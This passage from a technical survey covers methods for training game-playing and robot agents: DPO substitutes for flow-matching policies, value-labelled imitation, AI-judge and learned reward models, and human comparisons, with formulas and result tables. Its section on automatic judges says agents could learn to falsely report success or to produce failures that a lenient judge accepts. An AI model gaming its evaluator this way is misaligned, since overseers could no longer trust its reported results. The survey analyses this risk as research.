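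### Policies that don't supply probabilities

DPO needs the probability of each recorded action. OpenVLA provides this because it chooses each part of a movement from 256 options. π0.5 generates movements by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them in a direction the network predicts, until they form a short sequence of movements. To find the probability of a sequence, a developer would have to follow the whole process and calculate how much it stretches or squeezes the space of possible movements. This takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

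Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, uses the network's prediction error as a substitute. Let $x_1$ be the recorded movement, $x_0$ random noise and $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ a mixture of the two. The correct direction from noise to movement is $x_1 - x_0$, and the substitute for the log-probability is

$$\log \tilde p_\theta(x_1) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_t \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted direction and $t$ takes four values between 0 and 1. A small error suggests that the policy is likely to produce the movement. The current and reference policies face the same noise, so the difference between their errors can take the place of the log-ratio in the DPO loss.

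Liu took about 200 pairs per group of tasks, without human judges, from rollouts of the fine-tuned policy with noise added to its actions. After DPO, π0.5 averaged 98.0% on LIBERO. That is 1.15 points above its published score, but when Liu tested the original π0.5 on the same setup, it scored exactly the same as the DPO version in all four groups of tasks. The substitute therefore did no visible harm, but there is no evidence that it helped. OpenVLA, which needs no substitute, improved from 63% to 73% in Liu's tests, though its published average before DPO was 76.5%.

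*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar substitute under harder conditions, using real two-armed robots and preferences from people. When the robot made a mistake, an operator returned it to a point just before the error, restored the scene and demonstrated the right movement. The mistake and the correction formed a pair with the same starting state.

The team also changed the loss to rule out the failure of policy B, which lowered the probability of both runs. Writing $r$ for an action's DPO score, they added a proximal term for each action in the pair:

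$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(r) + \log \sigma(-r)\big]$$

This is smallest at $r = 0$ and grows as the score moves away from zero in either direction. In the earlier example, it brings the total loss to 1.85 for policy A, 2.08 for the reference and 2.23 for policy B, so the loss no longer gives any reason to choose B.

The team compared versions of the loss on one task, packing cosmetics, after a single round of corrections. The objects started either in familiar positions or in areas the imitation data didn't cover.

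| Loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation of the corrections | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and proximal term | 88% | 81% |
| DPO, proximal term and imitation | 94% | 91% |

Plain DPO ruined the policy, and DPO with imitation added still did worse than imitating the operators' corrections alone. With the proximal term added too, also learning from the robot's mistakes improved results, mostly in new positions. After three rounds on four tasks, the full method succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts, compared with 85% to 93% for imitating the corrections alone.

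## The case for rewards that need no human comparisons

DPO and the full pipeline both require someone or something to compare attempts. Some researchers keep imitation and reinforcement learning but take the reward from the result of the task or from a general AI model.

The main argument for rewards that need no human comparisons is that they save human labour. Labelling 1,019 attempts at computer tasks for *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took roughly 800 hours of human work. Three people independently judged each attempt from its full record, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The *Bleeding Edge* agent played more than nine times as many episodes in a day. Checking the result also measures each attempt against an absolute standard, whereas comparing two failed attempts doesn't reveal that both failed.

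Many tasks already come with a way to check the result. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained its agent for 3D games by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved starting point, a written instruction and a function that verifies the result. Some results are hard to check in code because commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so the team's automatic tests detect messages on the screen. When success produces no message or other visible sign, five people rate each video.

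### Learning which actions helped

A label for the result doesn't show which of the agent's many actions caused it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, address this with a value function. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and their model $\pi^*_{0.6}$ is a vision-language-action model. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, which sets the reward at every step:

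$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The total reward of a successful attempt is therefore the negative of the number of steps it took. The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large enough to give failures a low total.

Like PPO's value estimate, the value function $V$ predicts how much reward is still to come. It is a separate network that sees the camera images and the instruction, and it learns from what happened after each step of the recorded attempts. If the robot is likely to succeed, $V$ is roughly minus the number of steps left. The team then calculates the advantage of an action from the change in $V$ over the next $N$ steps:

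$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 400 more steps to finish a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = +30$, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 450, the advantage is $-50 - 450 + 400 = -100$.

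Each action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and every other action gets "Advantage: negative". The policy takes this label as an extra input and learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad. When the robot runs, the developer always supplies the positive label. This is the same idea as labelling recordings with instructions, except that the value function produces the labels.

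Bayes' rule shows why the mark improves the policy. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mix of behaviour in the data, then

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

Suppose the robot picks up shirts by the collar 20% of the time and by the sleeve 80%, and 90% of collar grips but 30% of sleeve grips earn a positive mark. Collar grips then make up $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24)$, or 43%, of the positive examples, so a policy that imitates the data correctly will choose the collar 43% of the time when given the positive mark. The method doesn't require computing the probability of an action, so it suits policies that generate movements by flow matching, for which DPO had to use a substitute for that probability.

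### What the robots learned

Amin and colleagues pre-trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised the task, and the team retrained both networks on all the data for it. In some attempts, an operator took over to correct mistakes, and the team marked these corrections as positive. The table compares the final models with the same model after imitating the task demonstrations.

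| Task | Time limit | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | more than twice the successes per hour, about half the failures |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | more than twice the successes per hour, about half the failures |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | about twice the successes per hour |

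Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. Operators' corrections may explain some of the gains, but not the improvement on T-shirts and shorts, where the robots practised without corrections. Box assembly got slower after the first round of practice and improved only after the second, so the method doesn't always improve the policy.

The team also compared its method with PPO and with a form of imitation that gives more weight to better actions. Policies trained on the same data with either alternative folded fewer shirts per hour. But PPO is meant to learn from new attempts by the current policy, and here it had to use attempts collected earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform with its usual data.

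These results required no human comparisons, but people still judged whether each attempt succeeded, corrected mistakes and reset the scene. Labelling each attempt once is less work than comparing many pairs, and the labels let the value function learn from failures as well as successes.

### A general model that sets tasks and scores them

Google DeepMind went further with SIMA 2 and used Gemini models for three jobs. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes tasks that the agent can probably do. The agent, itself a fine-tuned Gemini model, attempts them. Another Gemini model watches the video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

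The SIMA Team tested this in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. On a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the agent at first scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours. But the same Gemini judge supplied both the training reward and these scores, so part of the gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly.

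A further test measured how far the agent got in the game, without relying on the judge's scores. Gemini chose practice tasks that concentrated on the agent's weak skills, such as using the crafting menu. People then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions for working through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 agent and built a shelter within an hour. The team hadn't given it any human demonstrations of *ASKA*, so it must have learned the extra skills from its own attempts.

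Training in one kind of world also improved the agent's performance in another. The agent trained on navigation tasks in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive 3D worlds. Its scores, again assigned by Gemini, rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes.

The team did use a small set of human comparisons, adjusting the scoring instructions until Gemini's scores agreed with people's preferences between paired attempts. Gemini could then score any number of new tasks without further comparisons.

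### A reward model for many robots

A general model like Gemini can judge a video of a robot, but it may miss small physical differences. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a reward model specifically on robot manipulation. Their data include over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people doing similar tasks.

Robometer learns from trajectory comparisons, but nobody had to make new judgements for it. The team constructed the pairs in three ways:

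- It paired an expert demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task and labelled the demonstration as better. Where a dataset already had scores for partial progress, the higher score won.
- It paired videos of two different tasks and gave the model the instruction for one of them. The video that matched the instruction won.
- It played part of a successful video backwards, which looks like a robot undoing its work. The original video won.

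The network also learns to predict progress. If an expert demonstration has $T$ images, the target at image $t$ is $t/T$, so progress rises evenly from near 0 to 1. This target makes little sense for a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall, but the model can still learn from failures through the comparisons. Both videos in a training pair have eight images, so this model, unlike the *Bleeding Edge* reward model, can't use length as a sign of quality.

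Liang and colleagues tested how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in 976 new videos from three institutions. Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.31 for a model trained only to predict progress, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well. If there were no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order.

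In reinforcement learning, the robot uses the predicted progress as its reward and a separate prediction of success to decide when to stop. The team started with $\pi_0$, an older Physical Intelligence model, and trained a small policy to choose the random numbers from which $\pi_0$ generates movements. Within 45 minutes, success on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when the reward came from RoboReward, an earlier reward model. On a task with two stages, success rose from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, a mistake that Robometer learns to penalise by training on mismatched instructions. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so the gap on the easier task may be partly due to chance. People still had to reset the scene between attempts.

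### Coded experts that judge single steps

In a game, a program can sometimes judge every action. For *APPRENTICE*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple expert player for each of nine browser games, including *Pac-Man* and *Temple Run 2*. The experts read the game's internal state, such as the positions of obstacles, and succeeded in 93% of their attempts. The agent the researchers trained sees only screenshots and the current state of the keyboard and mouse.

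The agent first imitated 1,125 successful runs by the experts. It then played for itself, and in every situation it reached, the expert for that game supplied the right action. The agent learned from this in two ways. It imitated the expert's action, much as in DAgger, and it also sampled a group of possible actions, each of which earned a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it has the same effect as the expert's action} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

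As in GRPO, the update depends on how each reward compares with the group's average. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step instead of one score per attempt.

Some mistakes matter more than others, so the team also weighted each step by how dangerous a mistake would be. A simulation makes the opposite of the expert's choice for several steps in a row and then hands control to the expert. If the character can survive at most $\sigma$ consecutive mistakes, the weight is

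$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{\beta}{1 + \sigma}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. A jump that the agent must make immediately has $\sigma = 0$ and a weight of $1 + \beta$. A step that tolerates nine mistakes has a weight of $1 + 0.1\beta$.

| Training | Success over 45 tasks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original vision-language model | 4.7% |
| Imitation of expert runs | 43.3% |
| Imitation, then expert actions in the agent's own situations | 28.1% |
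| Imitation, then step rewards | 39.4% |
| Imitation, then both, without weighting | 40.6% |
| Imitation, then both, with weighting | 57.8% |

The full method raised success by 14.5 points over imitation. Leaving out any of its three parts produced an agent no better than the starting one, and training only on the expert's actions made the agent much worse. Each figure covers 360 attempts, so chance in the test can't explain the largest differences. The method may depend heavily on combining the parts correctly.

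It also depends on having a good expert. An action that differs from the expert's gets no reward, even if it is just as good. Someone must write an expert player for each game and have access to the game's internal state, which is often harder than checking whether a task succeeded.

### How often automatic judges are right

When no program can check an agent's result, the case for rewards without human comparisons depends on whether a general model can check it. Sun and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models as judges on their 1,019 human-labelled attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Each judge read the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, saw the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human verdict most often, in 89.7% of cases. It agreed in 69.7% of 284 particularly hard cases, most of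 which the human labellers had disagreed on.

Across all the judges, accepting a failed attempt was three times as common as rejecting a successful one. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed it by less than half a point. The judges are therefore likely to give credit to an agent that wrongly reports success.

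A judge that accepts failed attempts does the most harm early in training, when success is rare. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successful attempts and 11.1% of the failed ones. At those rates, if an agent succeeds in half its attempts, about 11% of the attempts the judge accepts are failures. If the agent succeeds in only a tenth of its attempts, 52% of the accepted ones are failures.

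Reinforcement learning can tolerate some errors by the judge. With a reward of 1 for each accepted attempt, a success would earn 0.91 on average and a failure 0.11, so training would favour real success if the errors were random. But the errors follow a pattern, and an agent could learn to produce the kind of failure that the judge accepts.

Accurate judging also costs money. Judging the whole set with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, so a million attempts would cost roughly $100,000. Sun and colleagues trained their own open model on verdicts shared by several strong judges, and it reached 85.6% accuracy at a small fraction of the price.

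### Judges compared with coded checks

A coded check can be wrong too. It may not recognise every valid answer, and an update to an app or website can break it. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites human labels for web tasks, against which coded checks recognised only 56% of successful attempts. The paper's own judge recognised 79%, but 26% of the attempts it accepted had failed, compared with 16% for the coded checks.

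The SeekJudge system first turns the attempt into a written timeline. It then picks out one screenshot at a time and answers a specific question about it, because judges became less accurate when they were given many screenshots at once. All parts use the same small 9-billion-parameter model.

The team built a harder test from 278 tasks in 177 applications and measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of accepted attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts that were accepted.

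| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Human expert | 82.2% |
| Codex, an OpenAI agent, with GPT-5.5 | 77.9% |
| SeekJudge | 74.2% |
| The smaller of two open OSReward judges | 68.4% |

The team kept only the tasks on which a version of its own system gave uncertain results, so these scores should be lower than they would be on ordinary tasks. Even the human expert often disagreed with the official labels, which limits how high any judge could score.

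Judging single steps is much harder. SeekJudge's F1 for finding wrong steps was 38%, and a version with larger models reached 46%. There was little earlier evidence, since CUARewardBench, an earlier human-labelled benchmark, covers 346 key actions on Ubuntu. A general model can't yet replace the coded experts that judged every step in the browser games.

Wan and colleagues also trained two computer-use agents by reinforcement learning on three groups of tasks, once with coded checks as the reward and once with SeekJudge. Agents trained on the coded checks did better on the training tasks, but those trained with SeekJudge did better on new tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Success was measured with coded checks in both cases, which if anything should have favoured the agents trained on them.

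Most of the gain came from one agent, whose success on new tasks rose from 22.9% to 28.0%. The other agent's rise, from 30.2% to 31.6%, is small enough to be due to chance. SeekJudge has the advantage of giving partial credit. Its reward combines a score for the whole attempt with the average score of the steps, so two failed attempts can earn different rewards, whereas a pass-or-fail check gives both zero.

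### When success is not enough

Besides wanting a task completed, people may care about style, how gently a robot handles their belongings, or what else the agent changed along the way. A pass-or-fail reward treats all successes alike. The reward for $\pi^*_{0.6}$ distinguishes successes only by speed, so a robot that yanks a shirt into shape scores higher than one that handles it carefully but takes slightly longer. Human comparisons can reflect such differences without anyone having to define them.

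Supporters of automatic rewards can reply that developers should put these wishes into the definition of success or into the judge's instructions. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, and they began each attempt with the shirt in a position from which the robot often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. SIMA 2's judge similarly gives the agent a lower score for unnecessary actions.

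Automatic judges do worse with qualities vaguer than the collar, which is easy to describe and to see. Sun and colleagues had people grade successful attempts for efficiency (few wasted steps) and alignment (how well the actions matched the intention behind the task). They then had automatic judges do the same grading and averaged each judge's accuracy over the possible grades. On alignment, where giving every attempt the same grade would score 50%, the best of the leading judges scored 58.7%. Most of these judges gave nearly every attempt the top grade. On efficiency, where giving every attempt the same grade would score 33%, the best scored 71.4%.

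Neither grade covers style or side effects, and video doesn't show everything that matters. Robometer has no direct information about how hard a robot grips an object, and Liang and colleagues didn't train it to recognise dangerous situations. A written instruction can't make up for information the judge lacks. Even when the judge has the information, someone has to check that it applies the instruction as people meant it, which is why Google DeepMind went back to human comparisons to calibrate Gemini.

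## Can reinforcement learning manage without imitation first?

Every route described so far begins with imitation. But demonstrations take work to collect, and a new game has none, so a developer might want to train an agent from scratch with rewards or comparisons alone. Researchers have done this with simulated robots and simple games. On longer tasks, an untrained agent usually fails because it never happens to do anything worth rewarding.

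### Why the agent must sometimes succeed already

REINFORCE can't strengthen a behaviour that the agent never produces. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the agent succeeds $pN$ times on average in $N$ attempts, and the chance that it never succeeds is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Suppose an agent earns a reward only when it succeeds, and it starts with a success rate of 1 in 10,000. Jelley and colleagues ran 9,600 episodes in about a day. In that many episodes, the agent would succeed 0.96 times on average, with a 38% chance of never succeeding. A single success would affect only one of the day's 600 updates. An agent that starts at 1 in 100 would succeed about 96 times. The fine-tuned *Bleeding Edge* agent, which already reached the left pad in about 31% of its attempts, would succeed nearly 3,000 times even without improving.

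A low success rate is less of a problem when the simulator is fast. The agent that starts with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would succeed about 100 times in a million attempts, but if the game runs in real time, a million attempts would take over 100 days on one machine.

Comparisons have the same limitation, since people can only compare what they are shown. If the first 1,000 rollouts came from the agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, there would be a 90% chance that all of them failed. But people could still prefer the failures that came closer to success, so comparisons can reward partial progress and lead an agent towards its first success, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it nothing to learn from.

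### Simulated robots and simple games

Christiano and colleagues trained agents from scratch on eight simulated robot tasks. With only 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning with the task's own reward. With 1,400 comparisons made by a coded rule instead of people, they did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded movements that usually lead to success.

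These tasks are easy for an untrained agent to start learning. Their rewards depend on distances, positions and speeds, so even random movements take a robot further forward in some clips than in others, and an annotator can judge which clip is better.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. Agents learned either from 5,500 human comparisons per game or from labels calculated from the game's score. With 3,300 score-based labels, they came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on *Pong* and *BeamRider*. On *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, they improved a lot but did not match it. With human labels, the *Q\*bert* agent failed to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

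The best evidence for training an agent from scratch comes from the racing game *Enduro*. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the reinforcement learning method in these experiments struggled even with the true score. People preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing, and an agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the score. This was a single run, but it shows how comparisons can help an agent explore.

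Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, gave the untrained agent a way to produce more informative clips. Before anyone compares anything, their agent spends 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those the agent has visited. The reward is higher when $s_t^k$ is farther from $s_t$, so the agent learns to move in varied ways without demonstrations. People then compare clips of that movement. Whenever the reward model changes, the method rescores all the agent's past experience so that the agent can keep learning from it.

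With 1,400 comparisons from a coded rule, the agents did as well on three walking and running tasks as agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. They also did as well on six tasks with a simulated robot arm. When Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on the four-legged robot, rescoring improved the results significantly, and exploration improved them further. Exploration also helped a version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two of the three walking and running tasks. With human feedback, the one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons. It took 900 in 2017, though the methods differ in more than exploration.

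Rewarding novelty works well when the agent controls one body in a small space, because many unfamiliar movements are also useful. In a large game world, an agent can keep finding new places that have nothing to do with its task.

### Nine Atari games with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues tested most directly what demonstrations add to comparisons. They trained agents with imitation alone, comparisons alone, and both together, with three runs of each version. They used six of the earlier Atari games and added *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, which are hard to explore. An expert game tester recorded three to nine demonstration episodes per game. Each agent trained for 50 million steps. The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before reinforcement learning began, and they also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most of the comparisons came from a coded rule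 based on the game's score.

The table gives average scores for eight of the games with the full budget. For the last column, the team added automatic labels that marked clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the agent's first attempts.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
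| *Q\*bert* | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| *Beamrider* | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, points are so rare that two clips often both contain none. The pair then counts as a tie under the coded rule, so the reward model learns little from it. In *Hero*, an agent without demonstrations gained nothing from extra comparisons. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons did better than one with the full number of comparisons and no demonstrations.

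In the games that needed demonstrations, agents improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode. Half of the demonstrations worked about as well as the full set.

Demonstrations hurt performance in *Enduro*. The expert was a fairly poor driver, and the agent trained without the demonstrations scored more than twice as much. That agent also needed no human help to explore, unlike the 2017 agent, because it used a different reinforcement learning method. How much an agent needs demonstrations therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm as well as on the game.

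Adding comparisons improved on imitation alone in seven of the nine games, according to the paper's abstract and discussion, but the results section reports an improvement in every game except *Private Eye* (eight games). In six games the improvement held for every budget. In *Private Eye*, adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the team also used the demonstrations to create labels.

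The experiment does not isolate the effect of imitating first, because the agent kept the demonstrations in memory and continued to imitate them throughout reinforcement learning. When the team phased out this imitation, scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In the hardest games, the agent needed the demonstrations beyond the first stage.

### Minecraft from three starting points

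A larger experiment used coded rewards instead of comparisons. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) set agents the goal of making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft within ten minutes. Proficient players usually need more than twenty minutes. The agents earned a reward for each item on the way, from logs and planks to iron and diamonds. Training ran for about 1.4 million episodes, or about 27 years of play.

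| Starting point | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | almost nothing, not even to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of 70,000 hours of video | everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces |
| The same, then imitation of early-game videos | the whole sequence, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

Rewarding each step of a task doesn't help if the agent can't reach the first reward. The untrained agent failed even though the first item, a log, carried a reward. To get a log, a player hits a tree for three seconds, which takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half the time would manage this about once in $2^{60}$ tries, or one in a billion billion.

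The second agent got stuck at the furnace, probably because it almost never smelted iron even when it had the materials. The third agent got past this point after additional training to imitate early-game videos, which the team had selected by keyword from the same collection. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. People made the diamond pickaxe itself more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

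Here too, the agent had to retain what it had learned by imitation. Without a KL penalty for diverging from the pre-trained policy, the third agent never got beyond the four items it could already make, and it stopped improving after 100,000 episodes. While it practised chopping wood, it apparently forgot later skills that had not yet earned any reward. The team started with a strong penalty and reduced it by 0.05% at each of about 4,000 iterations, to around an eighth of its initial weight, so that the agent could eventually depart from human play. Jelley and colleagues found the penalty unnecessary on their ten-second task, where the agent had no later skills to preserve.

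### Starting from a large pre-trained model

New agents now often start from a network already trained on images, text and sometimes data from other robots or games. A developer may therefore be able to skip imitation of the particular task, even if training from scratch is impractical.

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to imitate 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones, then had them practise in the simulator. Without the simulated demonstrations, the policy still barely succeeded in the simulator after more than three million steps. It had already imitated real demonstrations of the same task, but apparently what it learned didn't carry over to the simulator well enough for practice to work. Demonstrations of the task may not be enough if the agent practises in an environment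 that looks and behaves differently.

Imitation in other environments can be enough if it transfers. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 improved in the survival game *ASKA* without demonstrations of that game, but it had imitated people in other games and could already do some of the tasks. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) similarly credits strong imitation pre-training with enabling its robot policies to learn from a reward given only for success.

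Training only a small part of the network, which worked for the *Bleeding Edge* agent, did not work for these robots. In that paper's experiments, training the part that produces actions while freezing the image-and-text model often led to collapse: success rose, levelled off and then fell towards zero. Shi and colleagues instead kept imitating the real demonstrations during reinforcement learning:

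$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{RL} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

Removing the second term substantially lowered success on the real robot. Agents on the hardest Atari games and in Minecraft also did better if they kept some tie to the human data during reinforcement learning.

### Going beyond the demonstrations

An agent that only repeats what it has imitated is limited by the quality of its demonstrations. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, identifies reinforcement learning from a robot's own practice as the main way that robot policies have exceeded that limit.

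Success rates support part of this claim. In Shi and colleagues' real-world tests over four tasks, one model's success rate rose from 40.0% after imitation to 64.0% after reinforcement learning, and another's rose from 45.9% to 66.1%. They tested only one trained policy per condition. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports a similar gain over ten tasks, from 45.9% to 61.3%, with both versions attempting the same 1,000 test episodes. The policies trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 231 episodes where the imitation-only policies had failed, but failed in 77 where the imitation-only policies had succeeded.

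A higher success rate doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything new, since it may just do more reliably what it already did sometimes. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for behaviour that the starting policy practically never produced. The team's robots could already move an object, and the team tried to get them to lift it higher, finish faster or throw it further, without new demonstrations.

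In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and the user picks the best ones. The policy learns to imitate both the preferred attempts and all successful attempts so far, with a label that tells the two apart. This resembles the "positive" label that Physical Intelligence used for its robots, but PrefPI also exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of behaviour:

$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{preferred}} - v_{\text{all}})$$

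Here $v$ is the direction that a flow-matching policy follows to form a movement. Suppose, for simplicity, that this direction is just a height, and that successful attempts lift the object by 10 cm on average and preferred ones by 11 cm. With $w = 5$, the value in the simulated tests, the formula gives 15 cm, which is higher than either average. The next round starts from the new behaviour, so small changes can accumulate.

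On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 attempts raised the object's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. In separate experiments, the time to finish fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and throws went about 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. In similar simulated tests, repeatedly imitating the preferred attempts without the exaggeration barely changed behaviour.

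PrefPI still needed demonstrations first. The pre-trained model failed every attempt at the real task until the team fine-tuned it on 100 demonstrations. The new behaviours were also variations on something the robot could already do. For example, users couldn't have preferred higher lifts if the robot had never picked up the object. In simulation, where a coded score ranked the attempts, pushing the policy further often lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

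### Why the most skilled imitator may be a poor starting point

Fine-tuning on clean examples can remove behaviour that later training needs, as it did with the *Bleeding Edge* agent's runs to the right pad.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes a similar case, comparing an agent fine-tuned on recordings of people building houses with one fine-tuned on the early-game videos. Before reinforcement learning, the house-building agent was much more capable and could already make stone tools. It also earned reward faster at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game agent overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. The final difference in reward was slight, and the two datasets differed in more than variety, but a developer who chose the agent with more initial skill would have ended up with the weaker one.

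Rho and colleagues ran a more controlled test of variety in the demonstrations. They trained two policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each, in which a robot carried a bowl at an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and only from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After training with PrefPI, the policy that had learned from the wider range reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The other reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%.

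A developer can also preserve variety through the way the agent imitates. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* proposes that the policy should allow for what the demonstrator might do but happened not to do in the recordings. Suppose a player goes left in all three recorded runs. Ordinary behaviour cloning would learn to go left every time. If every mix of the three pads was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate after three left runs is

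$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{3+1}{3+3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

with a chance of 1/6 for each of the other pads. After 100 left runs and no others, the estimate for left would be 98%. The policy therefore keeps trying alternatives where demonstrations are scarce and mostly copies the demonstrator where they are plentiful. The paper proves that this keeps all the demonstrator's actions within reach without making the starting policy perform worse than ordinary cloning. In simulated and real robot tasks, it also led to significantly better results from the reinforcement learning that followed.

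## How well do people's judgements of trajectories convey what they want?

Human comparisons are meant to give an agent a goal that nobody can write as code. The *Bleeding Edge* experiment can't show whether they do, because a coded rule made all its comparisons. In other experiments, real people's judgements made agents more useful to them. But people also rewarded behaviour that led to no useful result, and how well their judgements worked depended on what they watched and what they had to decide.

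### Marking moments in a single episode

The largest of these experiments is *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's 2022 study of an agent in a simulated playhouse. A person called the setter spends five minutes in the house with the agent, giving it instructions and asking it questions. Setters can ask for almost anything, from building a tower of tissue rolls to naming the colour of a chest.

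Abramson and colleagues found such episodes hard to compare because any two differ in the layout of the house, the conversation and the tasks. They considered having the setter repeat the same interaction from the same starting point. But the starting conditions are often hard to restore, for example with a robot, and long interactions diverge even when they begin identically.

Raters therefore watched one recording at a time, from the agent's viewpoint. They marked a moment as positive if the agent had completed an instruction or come closer to doing so, and as negative if it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, the agent would earn one positive mark each for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf, and a negative mark for knocking over other objects.

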